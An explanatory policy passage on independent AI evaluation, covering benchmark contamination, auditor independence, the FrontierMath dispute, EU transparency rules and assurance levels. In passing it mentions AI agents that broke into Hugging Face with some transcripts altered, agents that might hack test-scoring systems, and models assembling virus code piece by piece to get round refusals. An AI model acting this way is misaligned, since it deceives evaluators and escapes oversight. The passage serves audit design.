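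The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommended handling the flaws researchers find in AI systems through standard reports, disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Software security has used similar practices for years. The shared system is important because the same attack often works on several companies' models.

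The EU Code of Practice comes closest to adopting the proposal. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The promise covers only evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing users' data and following the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined. But the promise appears in a provision about evaluators whom the developer has selected from applicants, so a researcher who just opens an account may not be able to rely on it.

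American law has changed less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI safety research from the ban on circumventing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, and that an exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours in January 2026. They would limit the protection to people who follow established best practices, so that it doesn't shield careless work. Hurel and colleagues would require anyone protected to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within an agreed number of hours.

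## Access to training data and test questions

A model's weights don't show an evaluator what data the developer trained it on. Training data includes web pages, books, code, licensed collections and text written by other models. Access to it can reveal whether it contains test questions, whether the developer filtered out dangerous material, and whose writing or personal details it includes. Developers rarely share this data. Which sources they use and in what mix is a trade secret, and much of the material is under copyright. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that naming sources in public may expose developers to legal claims.

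Usage records are the prompts, responses and account activity that a product generates. They show how often safeguards fail in ordinary use, or whether distressed users return to a chatbot repeatedly. Tests can't show this, because they record only what testers type. The developer holds the records for its own products, and a business that builds on the model may hold its customers' records. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold them, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names from messages doesn't always hide who wrote them. Companies can publish totals instead. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used software to sort messages by topic so that no person had to read them. This protects users, but outsiders get only the categories the company chose.

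Evaluators often keep test questions private so that developers can't train on them. But the questions show what a score means, for example whether a biology test covers textbook facts or laboratory skills. Developers also have a fair complaint that they can't contest a bad result on questions they have never seen.

### How contamination changes a score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and 100 of them were on a website that the developer scraped. The model gets 60% of unseen questions right and 95% of the leaked ones. It therefore answers 240 of the 400 unseen questions and 95 of the 100 leaked ones correctly, 335 in total, and scores 67%. In general:

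score = (1 − c) × u + c × s

Here c is the share of questions that leaked, u is the success rate on unseen questions and s is the success rate on seen ones. Another model that had seen none of the questions and scored 64% would rank lower, although it is better at the task.

Anyone with the training data could search it for the 500 questions, drop the 100 that turn up, and rescore the model at 240 out of 400, or 60%. An outsider knows only the 67% score, which isn't enough to work out how many questions the model had seen, how accurately it answered those, or how accurately it answered new ones. A model that had seen none of the questions and was right 67% of the time would get the same score as one that had seen half the test and could answer only 39% of new questions.

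The outsider could write new questions of the same kind and compare the results. But with 100 new questions, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 10 points, so a real gap of 7 would usually go undetected. With 500 new questions, that margin falls to about 6 points. Writing that many good questions is expensive, and a lower score on them might only mean they are harder.

Leaks also take less obvious forms. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five:

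- The question itself is in the training data, word for word or paraphrased.
- The model has read the source behind the question, such as the published case report on which someone based a medical problem.
- The model learned in training how an event turned out, so a forecasting question becomes a memory question.
- The question is new, but the model has seen so many like it that it can follow the pattern without the intended reasoning.
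- The model finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web.

Keeping the questions secret prevents only the first. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents that report or discuss test results, and none of the documents dealt with all five. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the study's more detailed percentages deserve little weight.

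### Detecting contamination from outside

The simplest way to check whether a model has seen a test in training is to get it to recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a large attempt to do this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, every model reproduced the reference solution or details of the task description. Google's model recited one solution after GPT-5 gave it little more than the task's identification number.

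OpenAI found another clue in badly written tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. To pass one of them, a solution had to use a particular parameter name that the task description didn't require. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter name in training, from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

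Recitation proves that a test question leaked, but not how much the leak raised the model's score. A model that can't recite a question may still have benefited from seeing it. Researchers have therefore developed statistical methods that look for unusual confidence in the probabilities a model assigns to each word. These methods need grey-box access, which many evaluators of closed models don't have.

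*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models. LLM Dataset Inference compares the model's confidence on the suspect questions with its confidence on similar questions that it has certainly never seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses another model to write the comparison text. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third method, CoDeC, which shows the model one sample from a dataset before measuring its confidence on another. The first sample usually makes a model more confident if the dataset is unfamiliar, but it may not help if the model has memorised the dataset.

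Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) on whether a model had trained on given data were correct, and random guessing would get about half right. In one trial, which used models with public training data and samples about the size of a normal benchmark, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, CoDeC in 16 and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC got 16 right because it flagged everything as training data, including the portions that the developers had held out. Zawalski and colleagues had found that CoDeC clearly separates seen datasets from unseen ones. Both results can be true if CoDeC recognises a familiar kind of text but can't tell which part of a dataset the model saw.

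The most accurate method needs comparison questions that the model has never seen and that closely resemble the suspect ones. An auditor of a closed model will struggle to find such questions or to prove that they are unseen. An ordinary difference in style between the two sets can also look like a leak. Later training can remove the evidence, too. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that training on human feedback erases the probability signals that older methods rely on. For closed models, Angulo and colleagues think the honest entry under "contamination" is often "unknown".

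### What fully open models allow

Many companies publish a model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot examine what the model was trained on. Fully open models come with both. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained its Pythia models on a public collection of text called The Pile. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data for its OLMo 2 models, including the data for the later stages of training.

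With a fully open model, researchers can search the training data for a test question, count the copies and remove the affected items from the score. They can also train small models with and without the leaked questions and measure the difference. Because they know which questions the training data contains, they can check whether a method for detecting leaks works. Zarzecki and colleagues used training data records to mark verdicts right or wrong, and they conclude that open records are still the most reliable basis for claiming that a test is clean.

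Results from fully open models may not apply to the frontier models that most worry regulators, which are more capable. *Beyond the Black Box* reports evidence that larger models are more sensitive to contamination. Experiments on small models could therefore understate the problem.

### Keeping tests secret

A held-out test set is one that its holder doesn't publish. The holder may be a university group, a commercial evaluator, a government institute or an industry body such as MLCommons, which supplied unpublished prompts for Google's double-blind pilot. A developer can hold its own set, but then the public has to trust the company not to tune its models to those questions.

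Running a secret test can also expose its questions to the developer. The developer may be able to log questions sent to its servers, unless a contract forbids this or the test runs in a secure enclave. Brundage and colleagues include protection against gaming among their conditions for a rigorous audit.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if the answer is available elsewhere. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes how GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. An agent might also break into the system that holds the answers or the scoring code. Evaluators can look for this in the agent's logs, but Angulo and colleagues point out that some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in had been altered. Evaluators therefore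 need to monitor the test environment separately.

### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Leading models solved less than 2% of them, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%. Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a revised version of its paper released that day.

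A contractor on the project then complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch had told them to sign non-disclosure agreements and not to discuss problems by email, and the contractor believed most had expected the questions to stay fully private. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

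Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finalising the holdout set, so it had not yet checked o3's score independently. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it. Epoch also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

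A developer that promises not to train on a test can still run many versions of a model on the problems, keep whichever does best, and adjust its training methods accordingly. The score then gradually stops being an independent measure, even though the problems never enter the training data. Several people raised this concern in reply to the contractor's post. Using the problems this way also gives the funder an advantage over competitors who can't see them.

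Later results give no clear sign that OpenAI benefited. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. On a smaller, harder set, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. But a holdout of 53 problems is a weak check, because the gap in the main set would have needed to be about 15 percentage points to be significant.

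Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Public tests have errors too. OpenAI recommended a replacement for its contaminated coding benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken. But anyone can audit a public test, whereas few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could inspect most of FrontierMath.

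Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) presents a test that needs no secret answers. It consists of 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August, with software to check any proof. A model trained before then can't have learned the solutions. As solutions appear, Epoch can exclude the problems solved before a newer model's training cutoff. In the first official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four models solved none. This approach works when a computer can verify an answer that no human knows, so it is much less useful for testing whether a chatbot gives safe advice to a suicidal teenager.

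### The EU's public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models, and the duty also covers open-source models.

Developers fill in a standard form that covers every stage of training. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that smaller companies need to name only the top 5% of the web domains they scraped, or 1,000 domains if that is fewer. A developer can describe a private dataset from a third party in general terms unless its use is already public knowledge. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, checks whether the developer completed the form correctly but not whether a particular work was in the training data.

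Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. In March, the online magazine Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August. It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

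*GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, now lists 80 summaries of training data and 46 models that seem to lack one. It grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. Small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias, get the best grades. The summaries for OpenAI's language models get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's get C and D+. The lab grades partly on how well a summary helps copyright holders, so a low grade doesn't measure the summary's value to a safety evaluator.

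That value is small, however. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Each version contains the pages collected at a particular time. If a developer named the version, an evaluator could search the same pages for test questions, but still wouldn't know what the developer had filtered out or added from private sources.

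### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU gives researchers stronger rights over data from large online platforms. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask for non-public data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or to elections. The procedure has several steps:

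1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision.
2. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the project's funding and can keep the data secure. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.
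3. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

This route opened on 29 October 2025, and an application can take months, so it has produced little research so far. The clearest early results concern a simpler duty in the same article, which requires platforms to let qualified researchers use public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. If platforms resist sharing public posts, AI developers will probably resist sharing private records at least as strongly.

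The scheme would suit AI usage records best, because they raise similar privacy problems to platform data. It might cover some of these records without a new law. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold, although the Commission has to designate a service before the scheme applies to it. A regulator could let vetted researchers work on the company's premises or in another secure environment to study, for example, how a chatbot responds to users in crisis.

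A version of this procedure for AI models would have to change at least two of the rules. Commercial auditors would not meet the requirement to be independent from commercial interests, so they would need a separate route to access. The procedure is also too slow for testing before a release, when outside evaluators may have only a week. Approving evaluators in advance, rather than project by project, would remove most of that delay.

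To find out whether a test has leaked into the training data, an evaluator needs a reliable search of the data, not a copy of it. The developer then doesn't have to hand over copyrighted books or its mix of sources. Charnock and colleagues suggest that controlled interfaces could give evaluators secure access to training datasets. But an ordinary search on the developer's computers would show the developer the secret questions. The search would have to hide the questions from the developer and the data from the evaluator, as the double-blind pilot did for prompts and weights, but on a far larger body of text.

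## How auditors are chosen and paid

An auditor with full access to a company's models, records and data may still have a financial reason to avoid criticising it if the company chose the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence by who controls the auditor. Companies that review themselves are at the bottom of the scale, and at the top are auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the company and have enforceable rights of access. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall in between, because the company under audit pays a separate organisation to do them.

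Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency would go to another. Securities built on risky mortgages therefore kept their top ratings until the housing market collapsed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

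### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to leave it out of the report. An honest report may lose the client, while a false one may bring a penalty. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if the expected penalty exceeds the expected loss of business:

q × P > p × F × n

Here q is the chance that someone catches a false report, P is the penalty, p is the chance that an honest report loses the client, F is the annual fee, and n is the number of years the client would otherwise have stayed.

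In a hypothetical case, an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client that would stay for five more years, and an unfavorable report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship. Giving an honest unfavorable report would then cost the auditor an average of $2.5 million in lost fees. If only 10% of false reports are discovered, the penalty for one must exceed $25 million to outweigh that loss.

Few AI evaluators could pay that much. If losing $3 million would bankrupt the auditor, a larger fine adds no deterrence, and someone would have to catch about 83% of false reports to make honest reporting more profitable. Losing a licence can cost an auditor more than a fine. An auditor with six other clients on the same terms would lose $30 million in future fees, provided the regulator is willing to revoke the licence.

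The model is crude. Auditors who lose a contract for reporting honestly lose only the profit on the fee, not the whole fee, so honesty costs them less than the formula implies. But an auditor who has agreed on the result in advance can skip most of the work, which makes lying more profitable. Many auditors would also report a danger whatever they stood to lose. But Brundage and colleagues point out that competition for contracts can bias auditors unconsciously, so good intentions don't remove the problem.

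The formula is still useful for comparing reforms. If checks on auditors raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the necessary penalty would fall from $25 million to $5 million. If someone else assigned and paid the auditor, the auditor would not lose business by writing an unfavourable report, so even a small expected penalty would be enough to encourage honesty.

### The Gujarat experiment

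The best evidence on such reforms comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator.

The scheme had several safeguards on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

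Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
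- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

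Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as compliant, but the back-checks found that 56% were.

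The new rules cut this gap of 29 percentage points by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with better ones. This also suggests that the bias of auditors who depend on their clients is not a fixed trait.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from Duflo and colleagues' research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because only the dirtiest plants had much reason to fear better information. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases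 where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that higher fees would have had much effect without back-checks, because auditors could have kept the extra money without reporting more accurately. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. But they followed the scheme for only two years, and they warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

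Gujarat then adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academics in 2012, and introduced them in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials have any say in the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL reports no measurements of how honest the audits have been since. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's 2025 national audit rules also require random selection.

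### From factories to frontier developers

In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people worldwide to evaluate the safety of frontier models.

Random assignment can work even with three auditors, because a harsh report still wouldn't affect who gets the next job. But one auditor may have a conflict of interest and another may lack the right expertise, which leaves only one to assign. The other parts of the package are harder to carry out with so few auditors. A regulator may hesitate to disqualify one of only three, and the people who recheck an audit may be friends or competitors of those who did it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields should stay with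 a client for more than a year, since they need time to learn how it works. This surely applies to AI, but it also gives auditor and client more time to become close.

An auditor with few clients can become too dependent on one of them. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor as too dependent if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. If all clients paid equal fees, an auditor would need at least seven to stay under 15% and at least ten to stay within 10%. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher threshold, though auditors could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

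Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than AI audits. Two teams can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the numbers. A second team can rerun a test on an AI model if the developer has kept that version, but much of an audit consists of judgements, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Honest auditors may disagree on these, so bonuses for agreeing with the back-check could reward conformity. Random rechecks would work best on the factual parts of an audit, such as test scores and whether the auditor examined the records it cites.

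An auditor in Gujarat could measure smoke at the plant, but much of the evidence about a frontier model exists only on the developer's computers. Independent payment doesn't help an auditor who can't see that evidence. The plants also cut their pollution because they feared a regulator, and a voluntary audit has no regulator behind it.

### Other ways to choose and pay

In an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, including levies, pools run by regulators, and payment by insurers or business customers. They recommend none because there is so little evidence, but in January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year. So far, companies have mostly continued to choose their own auditors. In September, for example, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as a partner for embedded evaluation.

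Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay a levy into a common fund, with larger contributions for larger companies or more complex evaluations. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate bids. This quality requirement matters because prices for the Gujarat audits had fallen too low to pay for real audits. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but it couldn't pick its own. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block a repeat.

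If six developers each needed two $1 million audits a year, the fund would have to raise $12 million a year, which is not much by the industry's standards. The four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and have an interest in more work for evaluators, but their design is the closest of these options to what worked in Gujarat.

Industry-funded oversight in other fields offers only partial precedents for AI auditing. American listed companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, but the companies still hire their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees for the review of their products, but a government agency does the reviewing. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, initially worth $130 million, for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta for further funding.

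**Assignment by a regulator.** The company can also pay the auditor directly if it has no say in who gets the job. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person". The firm always pays, and the regulator may appoint the reviewer itself. A similar power would suit investigations of AI incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, it would have let a regulator choose the investigators and the dates they examined, instead of leaving both to OpenAI. However, a regulator might favour auditors who cause it no trouble.

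**Rotation.** A limit on how long an auditor may keep a client reduces the future business the auditor could lose by being honest. In the earlier example, an auditor with two years left instead of five would risk $1 million, and the necessary penalty would fall to $10 million. In the final year the auditor has nothing to lose from that client, but a reputation for leniency may still attract the next client. Gujarat's three-year limit failed to prevent widespread false reporting. In a market as small as frontier AI, the same few auditors would also soon return to the same clients.

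Insurers could choose and pay auditors. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention. However, an insurer whose policy has a $500 million limit has little reason to distinguish between a $1 billion disaster and a much larger one, and none to investigate harms the policy excludes. It might also keep the audit report private.

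Customers that use a model, such as hospitals or banks, could pay for its audit, but each would prefer to let another customer pay unless they pooled their money.

**Public evaluators.** Government institutes don't depend on fees from the companies they evaluate. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, considerably more than its American counterpart. Some of the proposals that CDT reviews would create a single testing body, or a government body that approves models before release. Public evaluators can work with classified information, which private auditors often can't. But governments can cut public evaluators' budgets or press them for convenient findings, and salary caps make it hard for them to compete with AI companies for staff.

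**Professional rules.** The least disruptive option lets companies keep choosing their auditors but regulates who may do the work. On 29 September 2026 the White House released a voluntary accord in which large AI companies agreed to bring in outside assessors. Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026), published in Fortune that November, that the accord has a serious gap because it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In one of her examples, a firm tests safety controls that it helped to design. California's new law on verification organisations at least makes independence a condition of official designation.

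Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article acknowledges, so stricter entry requirements could help it against less established competitors. She is still right about the gap, but certification didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. Independent review is the most promising of her proposals, particularly if reviewers repeat some of the work rather than just read the paperwork.

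The arrangement with the best evidence behind it combines a levy, assignment from a pool of qualified auditors, and random rechecks. It has to be required by law, because a company that expects a bad report has good reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

### Dependence without fees

METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, have opposite policies on fees. METR relies mainly on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Its approach is easier to expand, since donors are unlikely to pay for every compulsory audit. METR's approach prevents a company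 from using fees as leverage, but the company can still withhold other things the evaluator needs.

The most important of these things is access. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators who want to test a developer's next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would upset the developer. In the formula, F then stands for the value of next year's access. For an organisation whose reputation and donations depend on examining the newest models, that access may be worth more than a fee. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports and kept working with the company, so evaluators can criticise a developer without losing access. They may still soften their wording, which outsiders would find hard to detect. A legal right of access would weaken this pressure, whoever pays the evaluator.

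METR also gets what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, meaning free use of their models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and gave free access as an example. She also said that METR was open to donations from some employees of AI companies, which it has since ruled out. Free access is harder to give up because heavy use of frontier models is expensive, but a public fund could pay for that use.

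Hiring also ties evaluators to developers, because both recruit from the same small group of experts and developers pay far more. An evaluator whose findings embarrass a company may later want to work there. Evaluators who used to work for a developer may own its shares, which can be hard to sell quickly if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also propose a waiting period between jobs, but suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction where the wait would exclude too many experts. Kalkar and colleagues would extend the ban on share ownership to evaluators' immediate families and stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess.

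Evaluators may also be linked through their funding. METR's supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models itself, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Neither arrangement gives a developer any influence, but if METR and the institute reach the same conclusion, readers shouldn't treat their findings as entirely independent. Nor are evaluators entirely independent if they share a few large donors, since they may all neglect a risk that those donors consider unimportant.

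Shared software can have a similar effect. Auditors increasingly use AI models to read through records, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an auditor and a company that rely on the same model are likely to share its blind spots. If each misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fault in 1% of cases. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, this rises to 5.5%. An auditor can reduce the risk by using another developer's model, although that may mean accepting free credits from the company's competitor.

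## Levels of assurance and the supervision of auditors

An auditor with no financial reason to lie can still mislead readers who think a report covers more than it does. An audit conclusion applies to particular systems at a particular time, judged against a particular standard and with a certain degree of confidence. Accountants distinguish "limited" assurance, in which they report finding nothing to suggest a problem, from "reasonable" assurance, in which they have enough evidence to endorse the claim itself. Neither term means the result was good, since an auditor can be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

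A hypothetical case shows how much the depth of an audit matters. Suppose that one company in five has a serious hidden fault, and that an audit never raises a false alarm but finds a real fault only with probability d. The chance that a company with a clean report still has the fault is:

0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

If an audit has a 30% chance of detecting a fault that is present, a clean report lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 15%. If the chance of detection is 90%, a clean report lowers that probability to about 2%. But if the company is hiding the fault and the audit can't detect concealment, the chance of detection is close to zero, and a clean report is almost no evidence that the fault is absent.

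### Abstraction errors

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion about a company even if all their findings about what they examined are correct. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of "abstraction error," in which the auditor or the reader treats one part of the company as if it represented the whole.

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the best-known or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. An audit of OpenAI's public products in early July 2026 would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the company was still testing them internally.
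- **Configuration drift.** The model stays the same, but the company changes the software around it. For example, it might loosen a filter or let the model search the web a week after the audit.
- **Non-compositional safety.** Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model may refuse to write a complete computer virus but write each piece in a separate chat, and an agent or a patient user can then assemble them. The reverse also happens, when strong controls make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.
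- **Boundary mismatch.** The company protects its public product well but leaves the model's weights on a poorly secured internal server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company. They warn that auditors otherwise tend to examine whatever is easiest, which may not be where the risk is.

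### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how many such errors an audit could have missed. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026. They assumed that heavy investment would begin soon when they estimated the dates for the two highest levels.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
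| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system. They can query several versions of it, read the model's reasoning and switch off its safety classifiers. They also see some internal documents about the system and interview a few key employees. For other information, they rely on "representations", which are formal statements by the company about facts such as how it trained the model. METR asked Anthropic for such statements in an assurance checklist, and Anthropic's first answer about training pressure turned out to be unreliable.

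A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An audit at this level can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but it can't find a second model that the company has not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not count as an audit in some other professions.

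At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence. They get grey-box access to several systems, samples of training logs, records of computing power and past incidents, and the documents behind safety decisions. They rerun some of the company's tests to see whether it conducted them as described, and they check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness, such as cherry-picked test results or a release checklist that staff ignore.

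The AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the areas they didn't sample resemble the ones they did, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The first assumption is weaker than it sounds. If a company made 200 release decisions and broke its own rules in 10 of them, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding no violations.

Probably no published review has reached AAL-2 yet. METR and Redwood Research saw more raw evidence about the Hugging Face break-in than an AAL-1 audit requires, but their investigation took days, not months. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could get enough time and access for AAL-2 if the companies keep to the arrangement.

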